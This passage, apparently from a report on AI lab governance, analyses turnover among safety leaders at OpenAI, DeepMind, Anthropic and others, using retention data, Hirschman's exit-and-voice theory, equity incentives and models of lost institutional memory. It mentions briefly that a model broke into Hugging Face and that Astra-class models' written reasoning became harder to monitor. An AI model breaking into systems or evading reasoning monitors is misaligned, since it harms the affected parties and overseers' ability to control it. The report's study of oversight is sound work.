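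Google DeepMind looks steadier, at least until 2025. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, led the safety organisation it announced in February 2024. Dragan, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and the co-founder Shane Legg all helped write the lab's long technical safety plan in April 2025. By then Dragan had been in post for at least 14 months, longer than any of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness lasted.

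DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in early September 2026 and into the department that also handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear of losing access. Neither outlet links the move to a leader's departure, so a count of departures would not include it. Yet the move may change the team's work more than a new manager would.

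Microsoft and Meta closed teams, which makes it hard to say who left which post. Microsoft's ethics and society team peaked at about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation cut it to about seven in 2022, and Platformer reported its closure in March 2023. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules. When Meta closed its Responsible AI team, most of the staff kept their jobs under new managers. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier technical lead of that work, later ran Preparedness at OpenAI.

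Less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its already small safety team had announced they were leaving, without giving reasons. A month later, two co-founders left within a day or so of each other. By then, half of the founding team had gone.

### Do safety leaders leave more often than other executives?

OpenAI also lost several commercial leaders in the summer of 2026. Axios names three: Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who left after less than a year; Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, who had been there much longer; and Fidji Simo, who ranked second to Sam Altman and ran applications. Simo left in July after medical leave but remained an adviser. Over the same two months, four people who had led safety or ethics work also left: Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal.

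Comparing four safety departures with three others means little without knowing how many people in each group could have left. If OpenAI had eight safety leaders and 30 other executives, half of the safety leaders would have left but only 10% of the others. If it had only eight other executives, 38% of them would have left, and one more departure among them would make the two rates equal. OpenAI doesn't publish a list that would let us work out the real numbers.

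OpenAI appointed Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, to replace Dresser, but it gave Heidecke's job to an interim head and named no successors for Achiam, Bakalar or Agarwal. I think this difference in replacement is better evidence of a problem specific to safety than the number of exits, though the sample is small and Lightcap's old post had already changed hands.

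DeepMind's best-known losses were outside safety. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced on 5 August that Demis Hassabis was giving up daily control of the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that the technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was taking over operations. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the departures of chief scientist Jeff Dean, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer and Nobel laureate John Jumper, among others. It lists none of them for having run a safety team. But an article about star researchers would probably not mention a safety manager who had quietly changed jobs, so it cannot show that DeepMind's safety leaders stayed.

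### What the published retention figures measure

The most quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of employees were still at a company two years after joining. Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic would lose about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company.

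These figures cover all employees and measure how long they stay at the company, even if they change jobs within it, so they would not show any of the turnover among OpenAI's heads of Preparedness.

The data firm Zeki, whose analysis Nolan describes, compares hires with exits among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so its data leaves out most of the safety leaders this report is about.

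This ratio also depends heavily on hiring. Two labs with 1,000 staff might each lose 100 people in a year. If one hires 200 and the other 2,200, their ratios of hires to departures are 2 and 22, although their staff are equally likely to leave. The same ratio can also be interpreted as success or failure. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that SignalFire praised Meta, where two engineers joined for each one who left. A year later, the same ratio at DeepMind was taken as a sign of decline.

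Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. A lab that hires *r* people for each leaver grows by *r* − 1 people per exit, so:

exits as a share of starting headcount = growth rate ÷ (*r* − 1)

OpenAI's technical workforce grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. Dividing these rates by net hires per departure (4.7 and 21) gives yearly losses of about 21% and 7%. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. They still rank the two labs in the same order as SignalFire's data, but the gap is much smaller than readers might infer if they took the ratios of hires to departures, 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI, as a measure of loyalty.

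Fast growth also distorts tenure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median tenure of Anthropic's employees at about nine months. A median that short can occur without high turnover. A workforce growing by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so half of its members would have joined within the past nine months even if nobody had ever left.

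Normal attrition also varies by occupation. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies left, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. Safety leaders are often researchers by training, so a chief revenue officer may be a poor benchmark for them, even one at the same company and rank.

### Which departures become known

Departures from famous labs get more attention. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, although he was a researcher with no team to hand over. A head of testing could leave a less famous lab without any press coverage. If two labs each lost ten safety leaders, and the press reported nine of the exits at one and three at the other, a count of reported exits would make the first lab look three times as unstable.

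People who leave in protest are also easier to find than people who leave quietly, which makes protests seem a larger share of departures than they are. Few outsiders remember Kaplan's orderly takeover from McCandlish, while Sharma's letter spread widely. Journalists sometimes exaggerate the share further. Tech Brew presented one week's exits as key safety people leaving over ethical concerns. Its examples included Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT, but also the two xAI co-founders, whose farewells were friendly and who, in Tech Brew's account, raised no ethical complaint.

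Dismissals can take longer to emerge. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, whom Tech Brew calls a safety executive, in early January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about a month later, and without its story her exit might never have become public. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, but the timing alone cannot establish why OpenAI fired her.

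Ranking labs by how many safety leaders have left could favour those that invest least in safety. Labs with many named safety leaders have more people who can leave and more reporters watching them. A company that never creates a safety team has no departures to count, and Microsoft's ethics and society team could have no further turnover once the company had closed it. It is fairer to check first whether someone holds the responsibility for safety, and then how often that person changes.

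### What a real comparison would need

A useful dataset would list every safety post at a lab, including those nobody has left. It would record when the lab created each post, each holder's start and end dates, any internal moves or vacancies, and whether the lab later abolished the post. It would need the same details for other executives of similar rank at the same lab, including those still in office. Researchers could then divide the number of changes by the total years served to get a turnover rate for each group.

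Even the best existing records are too small to compare labs reliably. Between December 2023 and November 2026, five leaders of Preparedness and safety systems at OpenAI left after a combined 4.5 years of service in that period, or 1.1 changes per year served. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post changed hands once in about 3.2 years, a rate of 0.3. If changes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 0.4 to 2.6 for OpenAI and from almost zero to 1.7 for Anthropic. Adding Sharma's post would raise the number of changes at Anthropic, but it is unclear when he took it up.

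Pooling data from several labs would make a difference in turnover easier to detect. If 20% of ordinary executives and 40% of safety leaders left their posts each year, a study would need about 120 years of service in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could follow 24 safety posts and 24 comparable posts for five years, provided they stayed filled. The frontier labs together might have that many, but the study would still need to separate resignations from dismissals and reassignments, which would shrink each group again.

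Stock-market listings will mainly improve the data on departures outside safety, such as those of finance chiefs. American rules require listed companies to report promptly when directors and certain top officers leave, and Anthropic has been subject to them since its shares began trading in November 2026. A head of safety usually falls outside those rules unless the person is also a director or one of the company's highest-paid executives, so news of many safety leaders' exits will still depend on a LinkedIn post or a leak.

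## Why safety leaders leave or stay, and what those who remain stop saying

The date on which a safety leader left a lab gives no clue to what that person had tried first, or to how colleagues behaved afterwards. The usual starting point for both questions is a short book by an economist. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and object, which he called voice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

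1. Every organisation slips from time to time, and its managers can often repair the damage if they notice it early enough.
2. They notice because people leave or because people complain.
3. The people who care most about quality are the first to see the decline, and the first to go if they have somewhere better to go to.
4. The same people would have complained most effectively, so their exit removes the strongest voices.
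5. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, can hold them back for a while and give their objections time to work.

Hirschman's best-known example is the Nigerian railways. When lorries began to compete with them, the shippers who most minded bad service, and were most likely to fight for improvement, switched to the roads. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing them put little pressure on managers. Hirschman concluded that exit had achieved nothing there while voice was "fatally weakened".

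### How well the argument fits a safety leader

Hirschman assumes that managers would fix the problem if they knew about it, which is sometimes true at a lab. A well-timed objection might have corrected OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face. But Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over a long disagreement about priorities. Executives who have decided to accept less testing for a faster release already know what they are giving up, so a safety leader needs bargaining power to change their minds.

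Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* shows where such power could come from. In this model, leaving is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by changing their policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of the total gain from avoiding the exit. Suppose a lab's safety leader will quit unless the lab delays a release, and the delay would cost $50 million. If the departure would cost $20 million in disruption and embarrassment, the executives will accept it. If it would cost $80 million, delaying the release leaves the lab $30 million better off, and the two sides can bargain over that gain.

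Repeated turnover probably changes this calculation. Executives who have seen several safety leaders leave without much harm to the business will expect less harm from the next departure. The next leader then has less influence from the first day, however good their arguments are. No study has measured this at a lab, but it follows from the model if executives learn from experience.

Exit is also a poorer signal from an employee than from a customer, because a lost customer takes revenue away, whereas a departing safety leader may leave the company with one fewer obstacle. The reason for leaving is often unclear too, because safety leaders have also left to write code again, study poetry or see more of their children. In a 1974 review of Hirschman's book, the political theorist Brian Barry pointed out that the choice to stay or leave is separate from the choice to speak or keep quiet. Leike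 left and spoke out, while Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI without giving a public reason, so outsiders can learn very little from his exit.

Hirschman allowed for people who resign in protest and keep pressing for change from outside. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on AGI readiness, came close to this in October 2024. His reasons for leaving included the limits on publishing and a wish for independence, and he argued that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it. He also thought he had done much of what he had come to OpenAI to do. He left partly to be able to say more, so he was not simply giving up on voice.

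It is harder to know whether the people who care most leave first. Safety leaders can usually find other work, and Leike and Lilian Weng both moved to competitors. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) sets out two rival predictions about users of public services. More alternatives might reduce voice, because people can go elsewhere, or increase it, because providers have a reason to listen. But a safety leader who thinks a lab's models endanger everyone will still live with that danger after resigning. Hirschman saw that members in this position may stay longest because they care.

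The theory is therefore hard to test, because it fits whether the most committed person leaves early or late. In 2000, Dowding, John and colleagues reviewed three decades of research in *Exit, voice and loyalty*. They called the results "somewhat disappointing" and blamed a framework that is more complicated than it looks. Testing the theory at a lab is harder still, because outsiders cannot observe who cares most.

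*The Great Wall of Silence* (Brito Vieira, 2020), a study of authoritarian regimes, describes a double silence in which the people who leave stop objecting and those who remain have fewer allies and less leadership. A government can use this by letting prominent dissenters leave quietly, which relieves the pressure at home. A critic's friendly departure could relieve pressure on a lab in the same way, even if nobody planned it.

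But departures sometimes lead the people who stay to speak out. Hirschman revised his view in a 1993 essay on East Germany, where the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 helped bring others out to protest. Some protesters chanted that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation led two current employees to agree publicly with Coxon.

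A safety leader also hears other people's objections, a role that Hirschman's argument mostly leaves out. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) used two studies to examine how the effects of speaking up depend on whether the listener is a peer or a superior, and inside or outside the unit. According to a summary of the paper, speaking up helps a unit when the leader is receptive and has the power to act, and can do harm when nobody acts on it. During a vacancy, a tester who finds something alarming may have several sympathetic colleagues to tell but nobody with the power to act.

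Loyalty may delay complaints as well as departures. Hirschman thought that people who had given up a lot to join something, such as immigrants to the United States, would put off admitting their doubts and then object with unusual force. The same could be true of researchers who joined a lab because they believed in its mission, and Leike's case fits the pattern. But outsiders can't tell whether a researcher is staying out of loyalty or for the money.

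### The official dissenter

In the same chapter, Hirschman asked why American officials who opposed the Vietnam War so rarely resigned over it. He took much of his answer from James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House. Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) described how the government domesticated its dissenters.

The process can happen without ill will. An official raises doubts about a policy, and colleagues start to treat doubting as that person's role. They invite the doubter to meetings and listen politely. Speaking up eases the doubter's conscience, and the others feel they have considered both sides. Soon everyone can predict the objection, so they discount it, and it doesn't change the decision. Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state, whose colleagues regularly let him argue against escalation.

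A dissenter can always find a reason to stay. Thomson called one such reason the effectiveness trap, in which officials give way on the current issue to keep their influence over later ones. Hirschman added that a worsening policy, which ought to push dissenters out, gives them another reason to stay, because the worse it gets, the more dangerous it seems to leave it to people who have no doubts at all.

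Safety leaders run a high risk of having their warnings discounted because objecting is their job. An executive can easily attribute a warning to the leader's position and ignore its merits. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the chief executive decides, and nothing in the procedure prevents the chief executive from dismissing a warning this way.

Unlike Ball, who had only arguments, a safety leader may control a test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI cancelled a model in September 2026 after poor safety results, so its executives do not discount every warning. A leader who wants to know whether colleagues have domesticated them could record each objection they raise and any decision it changes. If twenty serious objections in a row have changed nothing, the leader is probably reassuring executives more than improving safety.

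### Leaving now or waiting another quarter

A simple calculation shows how a sensible person can keep postponing exit. Suppose a safety leader wants to reverse one decision. Staying and objecting gives a 10% chance of success each quarter, and a public resignation gives a single 25% chance. If the quarters are independent, the chance of succeeding within *n* quarters of staying is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% after one quarter, 19% after two and 27% after three. Staying is therefore the better choice from the third quarter. But if nothing has changed three quarters later, the same calculation still holds, and the leader can repeat it, get the same answer and stay for another three quarters.

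The case for delay is even stronger if the leader can resign later. Waiting one quarter, then resigning publicly if the objection has failed, gives about a 33% chance of success (10% plus 25% of the remaining 90%). This is higher than the chance from leaving today, and waiting two quarters raises it further.

These figures assume that the executives can always be persuaded. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nothing will persuade them, and that otherwise each quarter's objection has a 20% chance of success. The first objection still has a 10% chance of success, but each refusal makes it more likely that nothing will persuade them.

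| Quarters of staying | Stay and object | Stay, then resign publicly if that fails | Stay and object, executives possibly immovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 39% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 45% | 24% |
| 4 | 34% | 51% | 30% |

After a year of refusals, the chance of success in the next quarter has fallen from 10% to about 6%, so a safety leader would now have to stay four quarters for staying to be better than resigning immediately. The official dissenter mistakenly keeps using the original 10%.

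The choice then depends on how long a public resignation stays effective. In the first version of the example, waiting another quarter is worthwhile only if resigning then would still have at least a 17% chance of working. After the year of refusals, the minimum is 20%. The chance could fall quickly, because a leader who has signed off on three releases is a less convincing critic of the fourth, and resigning after a release cannot prevent it. If the model comes out in two quarters and the decision cannot be undone, staying and objecting has a 19% chance of working, compared with 25% for leaving now. Objecting first and resigning shortly before the deadline would be better than either.

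Real leaders don't know any of these probabilities, but they can write down what would make them leave, such as a broken commitment or a certain number of refusals, before they have new reasons to wait.

### Equity and the price of speaking

Safety leaders also have a financial reason to delay leaving. AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which usually vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. Someone due $4 million in equal instalments over four years earns $250,000 by staying another quarter. A leader in that position may sincerely believe they are staying to influence the next release, and have no way to check whether that is their real motive. Once the equity has vested and the owner can sell it, though, it has the opposite effect, because a wealthy researcher can afford to resign.

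OpenAI attached conditions to equity that staff had already earned. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained these powers and that Altman had signed. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

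In the example above, an agreement of this kind leaves people free to go but takes away most of the 25%, because an unexplained resignation puts little pressure on anyone. It also makes the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 poor evidence that they were content. The company didn't need to enforce the terms to get this effect, because employees deciding whether to speak could not know that it never would.

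In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked labs to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

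Seven people signed by name and six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Those four evidently thought that speaking might do some good, but they did not want the company to know who they were. OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement terms two weeks earlier, so changing the contract had not been enough to reassure them.

### Silence before and after an exit

Researchers have studied why employees speak up, stay silent or leave mostly in ordinary workplaces. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organizational silence" for situations in which employees widely withhold concerns. Their paper presented a theoretical model and did not measure how common silence is. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same ideas, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought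 their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. It also reports that 85% of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports the same percentage from interviews with 40 full-time employees in various industries. The two figures may well come from the same interviews, so they should not count as separate confirmation. In this sample, 85% is 34 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. Silence of this kind is clearly common, but the figure includes anyone who has kept quiet at least once in their career, and it does not show that people withhold the most serious problems.

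McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, collected data from several sources in 136 restaurants at two points in time. They found that whether speaking up was associated with leaving depended on three characteristics of managers that signal their ability and willingness to make changes. The study compared restaurants, not individuals, so the people who left need not have been those who spoke up. It therefore can't confirm the natural explanation, that people who object and see nothing happen then look for another job. The results are consistent with several earlier studies, cited in *Voice More and Stay Longer*, a paper on ethical leadership, in which employees were less likely to quit if they could air their concerns.

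If this carries over to labs, a safety leader's resignation may be a late sign of trouble, following objections raised when managers could still have acted on them. The restaurant finding also suggests that encouraging people to speak up could increase turnover if the managers who hear them have no authority over releases.

Safety leaders may go quiet before they leave. In *Quitting Before Leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) reinterpreted Hirschman's loyalty and exit as psychological attachment to an organisation and detachment from it. Detached employees spoke up less, even though they still worked there. So some people stay silent because they have given up rather than because they are afraid. Burris and colleagues studied speaking up to improve things, which takes effort and some belief in the organisation.

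A safety leader who has decided to leave can stop exercising their full judgement months before they go. Suppose a head of testing decides in March to leave but waits to resign until July, when an equity grant vests. The lab's records show the post as filled throughout the spring, but the head may have approved test plans that they would once have challenged. A lab that uses equity to reduce turnover could lengthen such periods while improving its tenure figures.

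### Is quitting contagious?

A leader's exit may also affect whether colleagues stay. The most detailed study of this, *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), surveyed employees at a company that ran about 200 golf courses, clubs and resorts, and at a bank with 45 branches in the American Midwest. It measured how embedded people were in their jobs, meaning how well the work and the area suited them, how many ties they had there and what they would give up by leaving. It then recorded which of them quit.

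At the leisure company, 8,663 people in 1,037 departments gave usable answers, and 2,001 of them left voluntarily within 18 months. At the bank, 60 of 234 left within two years. In both companies, people were more likely to quit if their co-workers were less embedded, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own embeddedness, job satisfaction and commitment. At the bank, the link between co-workers' embeddedness and quitting was statistically accounted for by the co-workers' job hunting, which included revising CVs, going to interviews and talking to colleagues about finding a new job.

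Felps and colleagues report a very large effect. An increase of one standard deviation in co-workers' embeddedness was associated with a drop in yearly quitting from 15.4% to 8.5% at the leisure company, and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. The drop at the leisure company looks too large, because the published regression coefficient, interpreted in the usual way, implies a drop to only about 13%. The bank's coefficient implies a drop to about 5.6%, which is closer to the reported 4.2% but comes from a much smaller sample.

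The researchers did not observe what employees saw or heard their colleagues do. They also acknowledge that they did not measure leadership quality or the companies' pay policies. A bad manager could make a whole department look for other jobs, and the data would be much the same as if the wish to leave had spread from person to person. The study also measured how ready co-workers were to leave, not what happened after a boss left. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, describes research on the subject as split into several seemingly separate topics.

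The same problem makes OpenAI's safety departures in 2024 difficult to explain. Kokotajlo thought that the AGI safety staff who left had each given up independently. If he was right, they left because of a common cause, such as disappointment with the company's decisions, rather than one departure prompting another. Recruitment is another possibility, since several departing leaders joined competitors or founded their own labs, where they could hire former colleagues.

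These explanations predict different patterns of departures. If quitting spreads through personal contact, a departing leader's closest colleagues should leave first and go to a variety of employers. If people leave over a shared grievance, those who hardly knew the leader should leave too. If people are being recruited, they should go to the same new employer. A lab could check which pattern fits using its personnel records and exit interviews, but outsiders mostly see only well-known departures.

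### Fear and futility

Employees keep quiet for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They may expect punishment, or they may expect that speaking will change nothing. NYU Stern lists both beliefs, and a person can hold either without the other. In simplified form, someone will speak when

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, *B* is how much the change would matter to them, and *c* is the personal cost of speaking. Fear means a high *c* and futility a low *p*.

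The way a safety leader leaves can affect why the remaining staff stop raising concerns. When a respected leader resigns after losing a long argument, as Leike did, colleagues may conclude that they have no chance of winning if even the head of the team could not. A dismissal that staff connect with speaking out makes them more afraid of retaliation. Protection from retaliation would help after such a dismissal but would do almost nothing after a resignation like Leike's, when staff would need to see an objection change a decision.

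An anonymous channel can help show, roughly, whether employees have stopped objecting out of fear or because they think it is futile. Frightened employees are likely to stop objecting under their own names but keep doing so anonymously, as the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did, while those who think it is futile are likely to stop altogether. This works only if staff trust the anonymity, which is doubtful in a small team where a technical detail can identify the author.

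Someone who has already decided to leave may no longer feel responsible for what the lab does, which would shrink *B*. In that case, neither protection nor evidence of success would help much.

### Did the October 2026 dismissals chill dissent?

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, thought their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they emphasised unclear rules as a cause. By their account, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and Balesni had checked regularly with his managers. They argued that if behaviour that was normal last month can now get someone dismissed, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

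Unclear rules about sharing documents can make employees afraid to do harmless things, such as phoning an outside evaluator about a strange test result, whereas clear rules would deter them only from sharing the documents covered. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm its open culture. They also asked the company to share their letter widely among staff.

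Besides its public denial, OpenAI responded with an internal memo, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The memo may matter more to any chilling effect, which depends on what employees believe. Staff could become more cautious even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals, while unfair dismissals could have had little effect on a workforce used to arguing.

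Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, and that Balesni had discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives. Both suggest that OpenAI employees were fairly willing to speak up before October. If a similar petition now attracted only a few dozen OpenAI signatures, that would be a warning sign, though people might simply disagree with the new text.

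The three researchers' testimony is useful because they knew the culture well and had recent contact with colleagues. It is limited because they were describing the first days after the dismissals and had an interest in how others saw their case. Current employees would be better witnesses, but they are less likely to give evidence the more frightened they are.

To tell whether staff have become afraid to raise safety concerns, it would be more informative to measure what proportion of the problems that later proved real had been raised beforehand than to count complaints. If staff raised 40 concerns in September and 20 in November, they might have become afraid, or there might have been fewer problems after OpenAI paused some of its training. Fear would lower the proportion raised beforehand, but a fall in the number of problems would not by itself.

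A comparison between groups of staff would also help. The dismissals involved contact with outsiders, so they should have had the strongest effect on employees who work with evaluators or other labs. If those employees became quieter but safety staff with purely internal jobs did not, the dismissals would be a likely cause. If everyone became quieter at once, the summer's reorganisation or the pressure of new releases could explain it just as well. The embedded assessors who arrived in November also gave staff a new place to take concerns, which makes later months harder to compare with September.

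Even with full access, the numbers might be too small to be conclusive. Suppose that before the dismissals staff had raised eight of ten real problems in advance, and afterwards only four of ten. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Investigators would learn more by reviewing each case and asking, in confidence, who knew about the problem, whom they told and, if they told nobody, why.

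## What knowledge leaves with a safety leader

Safety leaders take knowledge with them when they resign, even if they have raised every concern, because they and their colleagues never wrote all of it down. Institutional memory, which is what an organisation knows from its past, exists in documents, routines and people. The documents at a lab like OpenAI include thresholds, test scores and staff reports for each release. But the departing leader may be the only person who remembers why a threshold is where it is, which near misses people argued over, or which exceptions the lab granted and on what promise.

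In a hypothetical test of dangerous biological knowledge, each question has four possible answers, so a model that only guesses will score 25%. The head of testing sets the alarm at 40%, the score of a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest, and then leaves. A year later the team switches to written answers, which a model can hardly guess, but follows the written rule and keeps the alarm at 40%. A model that knows 30% of the answers now scores 30% and doesn't set off the alarm, although it would have scored 47.5% on the old test and set it off.

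The terms of an exception are even easier to lose. Suppose a product team wants to release a tool before its monitoring is ready, and the safety leader agrees on condition that the monitoring follows within 60 days. If the condition is recorded only in a chat message and the leader leaves on day 40, nobody may ask about it on day 60, since the product team has little reason to bring it up.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report while Preparedness had no head, which raises a similar problem. To judge later cases consistently, the next head would have needed to know which features of the model had kept it from counting as a frontier model. OpenAI may have a full internal record of this, but its public explanation was one sentence.

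### Where a lab keeps its memory

In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson proposed that organisations store memory in five places. The table applies their scheme to a lab.

| Place | What it might hold at a lab | When the safety leader leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Reasons, doubts, unrecorded promises | Goes too, unless colleagues share it |
| Culture | Common beliefs about which risks are serious | Mostly stays, including any mistaken beliefs |
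| Procedures | Test scripts, review steps, report templates | Stay, though people may forget what a step is for |
| Structure | Who reviews what, and who can stop a training run | Stays unless the lab reorganises |
| Workplace | Which teams sit together and overhear each other | Stays until the teams move |

Walsh and Ungson added that outsiders hold some of an organisation's memory. OpenAI, for example, could consult METR's report on the Hugging Face breach even if everyone involved had left.

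An organisation's shared interpretations of past decisions may stay the same after key people leave, according to Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary of organizational memory theory. A resignation alone therefore removes only part of the organisation's memory. A reorganisation at the same time does more damage because the remaining staff also lose track of whom to ask. OpenAI changed both the people and the structure of its safety work within a few weeks in July 2026.

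Walsh and Ungson warned that memory can also lead people to automatically repeat an old response when the situation calls for a new one. For example, a team that has tested five harmless models in a row may not test the sixth carefully enough.

People below the leaders hold much of the knowledge. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak worked on finding out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact for the breach investigation. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These details come from the letter by Korbak and colleagues, who describe their dismissals as abrupt. OpenAI's files probably contain the conclusions of such work but may well omit the explanations that the team tried and rejected, and someone dismissed without warning has no chance to pass those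 on.

### A simple model of forgetting

A small model gives a rough idea of how much tenure matters. Let *K* be the share of the useful unwritten knowledge that the holder of a post has, from 0 to 1. The holder learns what is missing at rate *L*. When the holder leaves, which happens at rate *M*, all of it disappears and a successor starts from nothing. On average, then,

d*K*/d*t* = *L*(1 − *K*) − *MK*

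Gains and losses balance when

*K* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *M*)

If *L* is 1 a year, a new holder has learned about 63% of what there is to know after twelve months. With an average tenure of nine months, *M* is 1.33 a year and the long-run average of *K* is 0.43. With an average tenure of three years, *M* is 0.33 a year and the long-run average of *K* is 0.75.

Nobody has measured *L* at a lab, and the results depend on it.

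| Speed of learning | Average tenure of nine months | Average tenure of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (*L* = 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Medium (*L* = 1) | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Fast (*L* = 4) | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The model also assumes that holders are equally likely to leave at any time, however long they have served. Some therefore stay much longer than average, which raises *K*. The average would be only 0.30 if every holder served exactly nine months, and 0.68 if every holder served exactly three years.

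The least realistic assumption is that everything disappears at each handover. If records and conversations preserve a share *r* of the knowledge, the average becomes

*K* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *M*(1 − *r*))

Preserving half of that knowledge raises the nine-month figure from 0.43 to 0.60 and the three-year figure from 0.75 to 0.86. Preserving three quarters raises the nine-month figure to 0.75, the same as for a three-year tenure with no records. A lab that cannot keep its safety leaders four times as long could get the same benefit by losing a quarter as much knowledge each time one leaves.

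A deputy helps in a similar way. Suppose the deputy also stays for nine months on average, and the two learn and leave independently. At any moment, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them knows a given fact, compared with 43% for a head working alone. If they always leave together, as they might in a reorganisation, the chance falls to 60%. These figures overstate the benefit, because a head and a deputy who go to the same meetings will learn many of the same things. If they know exactly the same things and always leave together, the chance is 43%, the same as without a deputy.

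Vacancies lower the average further. The three named heads of Preparedness at OpenAI served an average of 7.3 months, and the post was vacant 39% of the time. If *L* is 1 and nothing is preserved, the average is 0.38 while the post is filled and 0.23 over the whole period. These figures surely overstate the losses, because all three heads moved to other work inside OpenAI, where their successors could ask them questions, and the Safety Advisory Group carried on during the longest gap.

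Safety systems had fewer changes of leader, but both Lilian Weng and Johannes Heidecke left the company. A company may lose more knowledge from one such departure than from two internal moves, even though every change puts a new person in charge.

### What newcomers bring

The model treats every departure as a loss, but newcomers sometimes know things that the organisation doesn't. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world. Each person has a belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its official beliefs, which starts out blank. Two things happen in each round:

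1. Where members disagree with the code, each of them may adopt its view.
2. The code may move towards the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than the code is.

Nobody in the simulation can check the facts directly. The official beliefs improve only because some members disagree with them and happen to be right. Once everyone agrees, learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

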